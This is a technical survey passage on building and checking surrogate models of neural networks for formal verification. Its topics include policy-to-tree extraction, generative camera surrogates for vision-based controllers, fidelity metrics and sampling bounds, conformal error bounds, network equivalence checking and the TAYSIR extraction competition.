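| Access needed | Probabilities of chosen strings | Next-symbol probabilities after chosen prefixes | Hidden states on a set of inputs |
| What the method guarantees | Exact scores if the Hankel matrix has finite rank and the chosen strings capture all of it | Within t of the network on every prefix in the table | Contains every recorded run |
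| Main cost | One large matrix per symbol, plus one | Queries for up to thousands of prefixes | Recording and clustering the states |
| Average error rate on the ten SPiCe networks | 47% | 37% | Not tested |

Weiss and colleagues needed 0.3 to 6.1 hours per SPiCe network for spectral learning and at most 2.5 hours for a PDFA. Building a Markov chain takes only one pass over the data and a clustering step, but there is no comparable error rate for it. Du and colleagues judged their 2018 model by how well it guided the testing of a speech recogniser and did not need it to predict the network's next output.

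A PDFA is usually the most convenient of the three for model checking. Adding up the probabilities of all symbols that lead from one state to the same next state turns it into a Markov chain. The chain's probabilities come from the network alone if the network generates the sequence itself. If the network reads sequences from elsewhere, estimating how often it fails also requires a model of those inputs.

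## Standing in for a neural controller and its camera

A network that steers a vehicle affects its own later inputs, because each action changes what the sensors pick up next. A proof that such a system is safe has to cover the whole loop, from the vehicle's state to the camera image, then to the network's action, and then to the next state. The equations of motion are often known, but the network and the camera are harder to analyse, so researchers have built surrogates for both.

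### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Reinforcement learning trains a network to be a policy by rewarding it for good results. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to copy such a network.

The obvious approach is to run the network, record its action in each state, and fit a tree to the records, which cover only the states that the network reaches. If the network always keeps a car near the middle of the lane, the records contain no example of how to return from the edge, and a small mistake by the tree can take the car there. Suppose the tree makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps in runs of 200 steps. It averages 0.2 wrong actions per run if it always recovers at once, but about 19 if every action from its first mistake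 onward is wrong.

VIPER therefore also collects the network's decisions in the states that the tree visits:

1. Run the network and record each state with the network's action.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Run the tree. For each state it visits, find out what the network would have done there, and add that to the records.
4. Fit a new tree to all the records and go back to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER returns the tree that did best in validation. The relabelling in step 3 comes from an earlier algorithm, DAGGER. VIPER adds a weight for each state, so that the tree learns the important decisions first. Let V(s) be the total reward to expect if the network acts from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the total if action a comes first and the network then takes over. The weight is

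V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions a. It is the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state. For example, if the road is clear and the best action leads to a total of 100 and the worst to 99, the weight is 1. If an obstacle is close and the totals are 60 and 0, the weight is 60. VIPER resamples the records in proportion to these weights before it fits each tree, so the second state turns up 60 times as often as the first.

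Bastani and colleagues show with a small example why counting disagreements with the network isn't enough. The network walks left along a corridor and takes a side exit near the end, which earns the full reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network on every step but one, yet it misses the exit and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but reaches a reward at the other end that is nearly as large.

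They also prove that, on average, the reward a copy loses equals the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the steps of its own runs, where a is the action the copy takes. Their performance guarantee requires a convex loss function, so it doesn't extend to decision trees, and the evidence that the weighting helps trees is experimental. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAGGER needed 7,967.

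### What a proof about the tree covers

Checking a tree branch by branch is fast. Bastani and colleagues measured how far a Pong state could change before the tree chose a different action, and this took under three seconds for each of five states. For a network trained on the same game, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

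For a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, they tried to prove that the tree never loses. This follows if a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The ball's motion and the tree's choices are both piecewise linear, so a standard solver can check this for every starting position and speed in the allowed range. The 31-node tree had played 50 test games perfectly, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. Either adding one node to the tree or lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 fixed the problem, and in each case the solver then proved in about five seconds that the tree never loses.

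The original network did not fail on this counterexample, but Bastani and colleagues say they can't tell whether it fails on others. The proof covers only the repaired tree, so a network that disagrees with the tree in a few states may still lose from one of them. If the network stays in use, the tree is useful mainly for finding failures to replay on the network.

If engineers deploy the tree instead of the network, the proof covers the controller in use, and the tree no longer has to match the network closely. The tree is then a replacement, like the compressed networks described earlier. It still has to perform well. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned a reward of 4,014, against the network's 4,189. The proof also has to use the right model of the world. For cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole, Bastani and colleagues proved that the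 pole stays up for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics. They also proved that a tree brings the pole back to rest from small disturbances, but that tree copied a conventional controller, because neither the network nor the tree extracted from it had this property.

*Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (Dathathri, Gao and Murray, 2019) presents a method for proving results about the network itself and tests it on cart-pole. The method starts from an action, such as pushing right, and works backwards through the layers. At each layer it computes a simple set that is guaranteed to contain every value leading to that action. The set at the input over-approximates the states in which the network pushes right, so if it contains no state from a dangerous region, the network never pushes right there. The paper contrasts this with VIPER's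 trees, which carry no such guarantee about the network.

### Why the camera needs a stand-in

The tree for Atari Pong takes the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as input, although the network it copied takes the screen image. A vehicle with a camera isn't given exact positions, so a proof has to include how the vehicle's state determines the camera image.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. It takes an 8 × 16-pixel grayscale image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line, a safety rule that is easy to state in terms of position. But a verification query also needs a condition on the input,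 which here would have to define every set of 128 pixel values that looks like a runway.

The usual check covers only small changes to one image, so it leaves out different lighting or skid marks on the tarmac. Checking every possible image is infeasible, since even 128 pixels that could only be black or white would give 2^128 images, about 3 × 10^38.

### GAN surrogates

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, the generator learns to produce images that a discriminator classifies as real, while the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent variables that account for differences between images taken in the same state. Its output has the same format as the controller's input, so the two can be joined into a single network.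 This network has four inputs instead of 128, and an analyst can specify a range for each.

The training images came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway. The first generator used layers that most verifiers couldn't handle, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network to imitate it. They divided the possible positions and headings into a 128 × 128 grid of cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle over every state in the cell and every allowed value of the latent variables. The equations of motion then gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this step showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided its heading is reasonably straight. From headings within 10 degrees of straight, it settles near the centre line within 16 seconds.

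These guarantees cover only images the generator can produce. To see how much that leaves out, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make. The distances were mostly small, but a controller can react differently to two similar images. The researchers also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced odd images near the ends of the original range. The narrower range still matched the training images well, but nobody can say which runway conditions it includes, because the latent variables have no physical meaning.

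Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, applied the approach to a car that must brake for a stationary vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. At first they could not prove any cell safe, not even one where the car was barely moving and nearly 60 metres away. The controller acts 20 times a second, and between actions a slow car moves much less than the 0.6-metre width of a cell. But after each step the method rounds the reachable states up to whole cells, so the car appears able to reach the next cell and, after enough steps, the stationary vehicle.

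Cai and colleagues reduced this error by joining several copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion into one larger network and rounding only at the end. They proved 384 cells safe with two steps per network and 2,669 with three. Simulation found failures in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. When the controller acted only five times a second, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, although the slower controller was slightly less safe.

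### A world model with physical latent variables

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a stochastic world model. A world model is a network that learns to generate what a sensor would record in an environment. In the colour version of the braking benchmark, their model's only latent variable is the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. A guarantee over the whole range therefore covers a known set of conditions, at least as the model renders them.

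The model first turns the car's state into 32 small feature maps of 4 × 4 values. Three further stages each double the resolution, ending at 32 × 32 pixels. The sun's height z enters near the end, through an operation called feature-wise linear modulation:

(1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z).

Here h is a feature map, and γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. The model applies this formula once to the last feature maps and once to the image before the final output function. γ and β are zero when training begins, so the model at first draws images from the state alone. The state therefore mostly determines the shapes in the image, and the sun's height mostly determines their appearance.

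Akinwande and colleagues chose each operation so that a verifier can bound it. The only unusual one is the product of γ(z) and h, since both factors can vary. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1 and y between 0 and 2, then xy is at least 0 and 2x + y − 2, and at most 2x and y. These four bounds are linear, which is the form verifiers use.

The training images came from 240 drives in the CARLA driving simulator, each with a fixed sun height. Whole drives were held out for testing, so no test image came from a drive the model had seen. Training took about 30 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues measured fidelity by the root mean square error (RMSE) of the pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

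| Benchmark | Surrogate | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN, simplified for verification | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grayscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

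The taxiing comparison is more convincing, because the world model outperformed the GAN even though the GAN's training data included the test images. The setup of the braking benchmarks favours the world model. The test images came from the new CARLA drives, while the GANs' training data is unpublished and may look different. In the colour test, the world model also received the true height of the sun, whereas the GAN's latent variables stayed at the middle of their range.

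### Verifying the braking system

The verification procedure divides the states into the same 10,000 cells and tries a series of methods on each:

- **Falsification** simulates 5,000 random starts in the cell. One confirmed crash marks the whole cell as unsafe.
- **Forward analysis** computes bounds on the states the car can reach at each step. The cell is safe if the car must have stopped before the distance could reach zero.
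- **Refinement** tightens the bounds and splits the cell into smaller parts, at most 36 except in three grayscale cells, where the limit was 144.
- **Symbolic analysis** bounds several steps at once, as Cai and colleagues did.
- **Backward analysis** starts from the crash and works out which states could lead to it. If the forward bounds at some step contain none of them, the cell is safe.

| | Grayscale, GAN surrogate | Colour, world model |
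|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, by falsification | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Safe, by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Safe, by refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Safe, by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Safe, by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

The grayscale result resolves every cell that Cai and colleagues had left open. It uses their GAN, so the improvement comes from the verification procedure, not the world model. The result is complete for this GAN, but the GAN has the lowest SSIM of the six surrogates in the fidelity table.

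The colour benchmark had no earlier results at this control rate, and its GAN was too large to verify on one GPU. With the world model, the procedure has yet to analyse 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

They also simplified the controller by estimating distance with a convolutional network instead of the original's attention layer, the main component of transformers. In a separate test limited to 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was much harder to verify but more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the convolutional network.

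The analysis lets the sun's height change at every step, although it was constant during each training drive. A "safe" verdict therefore covers more cases than it needs to, but a predicted crash might depend on the sun's height changing mid-drive. Because the latent variable is a physical quantity, an analyst could set the same distance, speed and sun height in the simulator and check whether the car crashes. A GAN's latent variables don't correspond to simulator settings. There is no comparable test for "safe" verdicts. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera, and that they trained and tested it only on simulated images.

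### Attempts to connect the surrogate to the real camera

In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing guarantee for the original system. Their world model has no latent variables and generates one image per state. Its training penalises differences between the generated and original images, both in their pixels and in the actions the controller takes in response. They ran the system with the original camera and with the world model from the same starting states, and derived a statistical bound on how far the two runs drift apart. Expanding the world model's set of reachable states by that bound gives a guarantee for the original system that holds with 95% probability over random starting states.

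The widening can be expensive. The table gives the share of cells they could prove successful, out of those where all 100 simulated runs with the original camera succeeded:

| Task | World model only | With the bound added |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 85% | 13% |
| Mountain car | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 93% | 65% |

In cart-pole, the pole must be within 12 degrees of upright after 20 steps. The error bound is 0.093, or 5.3 degrees when applied to the angle, so the verifier has to prove that the pole is within 6.7 degrees. Part of that 5.3-degree reduction is avoidable. The bound adds up the errors in all the state variables, so an error in the cart's position also widens the range of angles.

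The "real" camera in these experiments is the image renderer of a simple simulator, so the bound does not apply to a physical camera. A later version of the paper certifies only the surrogate and leaves extending the certificates to the real system for future work.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) computes linear bounds on each pixel from the ways objects in the scene can move, instead of learning an image generator. It then carries those bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. The method requires a geometric description of the scene, which Cai and colleagues consider impractical for complicated surroundings.

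Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, bound the perception network's error without modelling the images. They compare the network's estimates with the true state and bound the error separately in different regions of the state space, because a camera may blur at high speed or a laser scanner may pick up reflections at certain angles. The reachability analysis then allows any error within the bound. They tested this on mountain car and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. The method needs recordings in which the true state is known, and a perception network that outputs an estimate of that state. So it can't be applied directly to a controller that goes straight from pixels to an action, like the one in the cart-pole experiment.

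## Measuring how closely the surrogate matches

Akinwande and colleagues scored their camera surrogates by comparing pixels, but whether the braking system passes depends on how the controller responds to the image. An analyst therefore needs a fidelity measure that suits the property being checked, and must estimate or prove its value on the relevant inputs.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
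|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of test inputs on which surrogate and network give the same answer | Rare answers, and how far apart two different answers are |
| Mean squared error | Average of the squared difference between the outputs | A few large errors |
| Total variation distance | Largest difference between the probabilities the two give to any event | An event whose whole probability is smaller than the distance |
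| Worst-case error | Largest difference anywhere in a stated region | How common large errors are |

If a network accepts one sequence in a thousand, a surrogate that rejects everything agrees with it 99.9% of the time. Measuring precision and recall reveals the problem. Precision is the share of the surrogate's accepted sequences that the network also accepts. Recall is the share of the network's accepted sequences that the surrogate also accepts, which is zero for this surrogate.

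For networks that predict the next symbol, a surrogate usually counts as agreeing with the network when both have the same most likely symbol. If the network gives two symbols probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the surrogate gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the two agree, although their total variation distance is 0.48. They would disagree if the surrogate gave 0.49 and 0.51, although the distance would be only 0.02. Even a tiny distance can matter, because a network that produces a forbidden symbol with probability 0.001 may be only 0.001 away from a surrogate that never produces it.

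Mean squared error hides rare large errors. If the outputs differ by 0.01 on 999 inputs and by 1 on one more, the mean squared error is 0.0011, the same as if every error were 0.033. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, a network that predicts the path of a simple system 50 steps ahead. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, equivalent to a typical error of 0.045. The paper's verifier found 1,955 inputs with an error above 0.1, though it proved that the error stays within 0.1 on 97.2% of the input region.

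The worst-case error reflects any input where the surrogate differs greatly from the network, but sampling gives only a lower bound on it, because the error may be larger at inputs that weren't sampled.

### How many tests are enough

If a surrogate and its network disagree on a fraction ε of inputs, the probability that N random tests find no disagreement is at most e^(−εN), as in the random equivalence tests for L*. Setting this bound to 0.05 gives N = ln(20)/ε. To claim with 95% confidence that the two disagree on less than 0.1% of inputs, an analyst therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a disagreement. If the tests find one disagreement, the same claim requires about 4,700 tests in total.

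The calculation assumes that the analyst chose the surrogate before running the tests. If they try 700 surrogates on the same inputs and keep one that always agreed with the network, any of the 700 could have done so by chance. The number of tests needed then rises to ln(20 × 700)/0.001, or about 9,500.

Perfect agreement on 3,000 tests does not establish that the surrogate reproduces the network's rare failures. If the network fails on one input in 10,000 and the surrogate misses every such failure, 3,000 tests still have a 74% chance of showing perfect agreement. Bounding the disagreement rate at one in a million takes three million tests, or almost a year of simulated drives at ten seconds each.

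Like any sampling guarantee, the result holds only for the test distribution, but it extends to another distribution if the analyst can bound how much more likely any input becomes. For example, if no input becomes more than ten times as likely, a disagreement rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 1%.

Clun, Shin and colleagues (2024) show in *Rigorous Assessment of Model Inference Accuracy using Language Cardinality* that the sampling method can strongly affect the result. A common way to measure precision is to walk randomly through the learned automaton and stop with a fixed probability at each accepting state. In their example, the correct automaton requires b as the second symbol, but the learned one allows any of five symbols there, so exactly one in five of its sequences with two or more symbols is correct. Both automata also accept the empty sequence, so a high stopping probability yields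 mostly correct sequences. The measured precision ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, depending on the stopping probability.

Instead of sampling, Clun and colleagues build an automaton for the sequences that only one of the two systems accepts, then count those of each length without listing them. An analyst can weight the results by how often each length occurs in practice. This method requires both systems to be automata, so it can compare an extracted DFA with the intended language but not with the network itself. To compare the DFA with the network, the analyst can at least sample each length separately.

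Conformance tests are good at finding disagreements, but they can give a misleading measure of how common those disagreements are. In another example from Clun and colleagues, one automaton wrongly rejects 11 sequences of up to ten symbols and another wrongly rejects 64. On a standard conformance test suite, however, the second has higher recall (98%) than the first (96%).

### Conformal inference

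When the output is a number, such as a safety margin, conformal inference gives an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. Fan and colleagues use it to find the δ of their (δ, ε)-surrogates:

1. Simulate the system at random parameter values and split the results into two halves.
2. Fit the surrogate to the first half.
3. Compute the surrogate's absolute error on each result in the second half, and sort these n errors.
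4. Set δ to the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 199 held-out errors and ε = 0.05, k is 190. If all the inputs come independently from the same distribution, the error on a new input is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. With probability 190/200, or 95%, it is among the lowest 190 and so can't exceed the 190th smallest held-out error. The argument holds no matter how good the surrogate is, but a poor surrogate gets a larger δ.

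The 95% is an average over possible sets of held-out errors as well as over new inputs. For any one set of 199 errors, the true probability usually lies between about 92% and 98%, so an analyst who wants to be confident that it is at least 95% needs a higher rank.

Fan and colleagues applied the method to several simulated systems. Their surrogates were Gaussian processes, a type of regression that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. When a region was neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, they split it at the point of greatest uncertainty and ran new simulations in each part.

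| System and property | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered car reaches the top of a hill in time | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Lane-keeping network limits the heading error | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lane-keeping network settles near the centre line | 77.2% | 22.0% | 0.8% |
| F-16 holds level flight without stalling | 67.2% | 32.8% | 0% |
| F-16 pulls up without exceeding a pitch-rate limit | 43.5% | 56.1% | 0.4% |
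| F-16 avoids the ground after a dive | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0% |
| Artificial pancreas limits blood sugar, five meals a day | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The "unsafe" shares can be too high because the smallest regions count as unsafe if they contain even one failure. This probably affected the F-16 dive, where the results matched direct simulation less well than in the other cases. The safety margin there rises and falls irregularly across the parameter space. Fan and colleagues suggest running more simulations or using a different surrogate.

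The artificial pancreas result has a more serious problem. Fan and colleagues ran only ten simulations per region, which left five held-out errors when the rule calls for the sixth smallest. At 95%, the rule needs at least 19 held-out errors, so the stated guarantee doesn't apply. In their ground-truth data, 6.6% of the parameter space is in violation, more than the 5% the guarantee would allow.

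For a claim about average performance, a bound on the surrogate's average error may be enough. In *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*, Esposito and Picchiami (2022) set out to estimate the average control error of a water-pumping system to within 2%. Simulation alone took about 60,600 runs and six hours. They then trained a surrogate on 1,000 runs and used about 4,500 more to estimate its average relative error, which was 1.1%. The whole surrogate process took 32 minutes and put the average control error at 0.148, compared with 0.147 from simulation alone.

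The proof assumes that an average relative error of 1.1% shifts the overall average by at most 1.1%. This isn't true in general, because the relative error may be larger where the values are larger. If the true values are 1 and 9 and the surrogate gives 1 and 18, the average relative error is 50%, but the surrogate's average is 90% too high.

### Bounds that hold on every input

Abate and colleagues train a surrogate, then use a solver to search the whole region for a point where the error exceeds the limit. If the solver finds one, they add that point and others near it to the training data and train again. They stop when the solver proves that no such point exists.

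The solver is slow because it has to handle a nonlinear target and a neural network together. Mathiesen and colleagues instead divide the region into boxes and, in each box, replace the target with a linear function plus an interval that covers the difference. An ordinary neural network verifier can then compare the surrogate with the linear function.

For example, suppose the target is x² for x between 0 and 1, the surrogate is 0.5x + max(0, x − 0.5), and the error limit is 0.1. The tangent to x² at x = 0.5 is x − 0.25, and x² exceeds it by at most 0.25. The verifier can therefore bound the target only between x − 0.25 and x. At x = 0.5, the surrogate equals 0.25, but these bounds allow the target to be anything from 0.25 to 0.5. The proof fails because the possible error of 0.25 exceeds the limit, even though the true error there is zero.

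Splitting the range in half fixes this. For x up to 0.5, the tangent at 0.25 is 0.5x − 0.0625, and x² exceeds it by at most 0.0625. So x² lies between 0.5x − 0.0625 and 0.5x. The surrogate gives 0.5x, so its error is at most 0.0625. The same limit holds for the upper half.

Mathiesen and colleagues tested surrogates with three layers of 64 neurons on nine systems. The older solver exceeded its one-hour limit on seven of them, while the new method certified all nine in 3 to 193 seconds.

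They also used the method to compare a target network of 4.2 million parameters with a 67,000-parameter surrogate trained only to copy it. The method proved that no output differs by more than 0.6 anywhere in the region. The proof took 89 hours on a desktop processor and more than 3.5 million boxes, although the networks had only three inputs. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method isn't practical for images.

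### Checking two networks for equivalence

A faster comparison is possible if the surrogate is a slightly altered copy of the network. Teuber and colleagues consider ε-equivalence, where the two networks' outputs differ by less than ε on every input in a region, and top-1 equivalence, where the networks always choose the same label. Finding an input that violates either one is NP-complete, as is finding a counterexample in a single network.

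Differential verification bounds how far two networks' outputs can differ by tracking the difference between them through the layers. This can give a tighter bound than bounding each output separately, which ignores that both networks receive the same input. For example, if one network computes max(0, x) and the other computes max(0, 1.1x) for x between −1 and 1, their outputs lie between 0 and 1 and between 0 and 1.1. From these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 1.1. But the values before the ReLU differ by at most 0.1, and a ReLU never increases a difference, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1.

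Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, does this for whole networks. On pruned networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, its median speed was more than 300 times that of α,β-CROWN.

Tracking differences doesn't help with top-1 equivalence. A large region usually contains inputs where the network's two highest scores are tied, and even a tiny difference can change the label there. Teuber and colleagues therefore require the labels to match only where the network is confident. VeryDiff proved over four times as many of these queries as α,β-CROWN. Its advantage depends on the two networks having the same number of layers and similar weights, so it suits a pruned copy but not a student trained from scratch.

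Other tools make related comparisons. The procedure in *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) divides an input region into pieces where two networks are both linear, and returns the pieces where they differ by more than ε. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a network with a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts meant to explain some behaviour. It bounds how much their scores for the correct label can differ on any input near a given one.

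*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends VeryDiff's approach so that it can compare one network's outputs on two similar inputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues work on the same problem in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) and call such comparisons "much underexplored". *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) covers much larger models, but it checks whether two implementations compute exactly the same function, and a simplified surrogate generally doesn't match the original network exactly.

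### The TAYSIR competition

The 2023 TAYSIR competition scored surrogates from different teams on the same networks. Eyraud and colleagues selected 21 networks for the competition itself from more than 10,000 they had trained. Eleven classified sequences, and ten were language models that assign probabilities to them. The training data included artificial languages, natural language, proteins and software. More than 40 teams registered, but only seven submitted a surrogate.

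The score, where lower is better, was

½ × error + ¼ × memory ratio + ¼ × time ratio.

The ratios compared the surrogate's memory and processor time with the network's. For classifiers, the error was the share of test sequences on which the surrogate and the network disagreed. For the language models, the error was the mean squared error multiplied by a constant, because it would otherwise have been too small to affect the score.

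On six of the nine artificial classification tasks, the top three teams' surrogates made at most two errors per 100,000 sequences. Memory use then decided the ranking, so on one task a surrogate with an error ranked above two that had none. The memory figures meant little, because even an empty surrogate used about 120 megabytes in the competition's software.

The worst failure was on a network that classified proteins as enzymes or non-enzymes. Three surrogates, including the organisers' baseline, had the same error rate of 32.7%, as they would if each always gave the same answer. The best surrogate was 0.02 percentage points better. On another task, one surrogate had an error rate of 7.3% and another 92.7%. These add up to 100%, so one probably accepted everything and the other rejected everything. An error rate of 7.3% therefore required no learning, and the best surrogate's 0.75% should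 be compared with that figure.

Muškardin and colleagues won the competition, but the error rates in their report are too low. For example, they report 0.12% for the 200-state DFA and 0.075% for the 7,708-state DFA, but the competition's results table lists their error on the 7,708-state DFA as the fraction 0.07503, or 7.5%.

The scoring formula confirms the higher error rate. The team scored 0.129 on this task. Half the error rate of 0.07503 counts toward the score, which is 0.038 and leaves 0.091 for memory and time. On the next task, the team's surrogate made no errors, used almost the same memory and time, and scored 0.089. The 7,708-state DFA was therefore wrong on 7.5% of test sequences, and the 200-state DFA presumably on 12%. With the same correction, the error rates for the three networks whose languages were not regular were 0.75% to 1.5%. The 18-state DFA that later failed stronger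 testing had an error rate of 0.002%, ten times what the team reported.

The 7,708-state DFA agreed with the network on all 10,000 sequences that the organisers had supplied. Muškardin and colleagues had already used those sequences as tests while building the DFA, so this agreement was weak evidence of how well it would match the network on new ones. Under the sample-size rule, the same result on 10,000 fresh sequences would have put the DFA's error rate below 0.03%.

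A DFA with a much lower error rate must have existed. The training language was regular and the network classified 99.8% of test sequences correctly, so the DFA that defines the language would have disagreed with the network on only about 0.2% of them, assuming both figures come from the same test set. This DFA would have been useless for finding the network's failures, however, because it makes none of the network's mistakes.

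On the language models, Muškardin and colleagues won nine of the ten tasks, with mean squared errors below one in a million. Errors this small are hard to interpret without a comparison. Their error was more than 3,000 times lower than that of the organisers' spectral-learning baseline on one network, but only 28% lower on the transformer.

### What a faithful surrogate can leave out

A surrogate can also score high on fidelity and still be much less accurate than the network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs. The network explained 87% of the variance in costs, and a linear model trained on the same data explained 78%. A linear surrogate trained to imitate the network explained 92% of the variance in the network's outputs, but only 67% of the variance in actual costs. The surrogate missed 8% of the variance in the network's outputs,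 which is about as large as the network's nine-point advantage over the linear model, so a surrogate can lose that whole advantage and still score 92%.

It is harder to explain why the surrogate did so much worse than the plain linear model. If both were exact least-squares fits evaluated on the same data, a gap this large would mean that a linear correction could remove most of the network's remaining error, which is unlikely for a well-trained network. Part of the gap may come from how Eshbaugh fitted the models or split the data.

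In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on the top 10%. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both ranges, but the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93. The surrogate was less accurate than the network in the middle range and more accurate in the top range. An analyst who looked for failures with this surrogate would miss some of the network's errors in the top range. If correct answers are available for some inputs, it helps to measure fidelity separately on the inputs that the network gets wrong.

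### When every step looks right

A surrogate can match nearly every step of a sequence and still have the wrong overall structure. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with the roles reversed, with a network imitating a finite automaton.

One example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. A model that chooses columns at random uses no information about the board. Yet if each column can hold 1,000 discs, the model's next move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because few positions have a full column.

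Vafa and colleagues therefore test pairs of sequences for two properties. Compression means that the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state of the automaton. Distinction means that the model tells apart two sequences that lead to different states, since some continuations are legal after only one of them. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every symbol in it a probability above 0.01.

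They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for journeys between points in Manhattan. They also tested how the models handled detours by replacing some of their proposed turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
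| Shortest paths with altered distances | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The pair tests show differences among the three models that the share of legal next turns does not reveal. But a model with a low score doesn't always make visible errors. The random-walk model did poorly on compression and still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half the turns replaced.

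Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that the pair tests depend on an arbitrary probability threshold. They instead look for sequences that make a model break the rules. They trained 24 transformers on chess games, and all of them made some illegal moves. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when it also chose its opponent's moves (with any illegal ones corrected). It did so in 67% of games against random moves, and in 97% against an opponent that chose each legal move to make an illegal reply as likely as possible.

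Both kinds of test work for surrogates. An analyst can take two sequences that lead to the same state of a PDFA, add the same continuation to each, and compare the network's probabilities. A large difference means the surrogate has merged histories that the network treats differently. The chess results are also a reason to combine test histories from the network's runs, the surrogate's runs, and a deliberate search for disagreements.

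## Checking properties and searching for failures with a surrogate

Using a surrogate to prove a property of a network requires a guarantee that the two match, but using one to search for failures does not. Khmelnitsky and colleagues' property-directed verification combines proof and search in one loop.

### Checking the rule during learning

The obvious way to check a recurrent network is to extract a complete DFA and then check the rule on it. Khmelnitsky and colleagues instead check every hypothesis that L* proposes along the way:

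1. Take the current hypothesis H from L*.
2. Follow H and the rule's automaton side by side, looking for a sequence that H accepts and the rule forbids.
3. If there is one, run the network on it. If the network accepts it too, stop and report a counterexample. If not, the counterexample is spurious, so give it to L* as a correction and return to step 1.
4. If H obeys the rule, compare H with the network on random sequences. If they disagree on one, give it to L* and return to step 1. If they agree on all of them, stop and report "property satisfied".

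Every conflict in step 2 reveals either a failure of the network or an error in L*'s hypothesis. Finding such an error this way takes a single run of the network, while random sampling might need thousands. Black-box checking, which Peled and colleagues introduced in 1999, follows the same steps but uses conformance testing in step 4.

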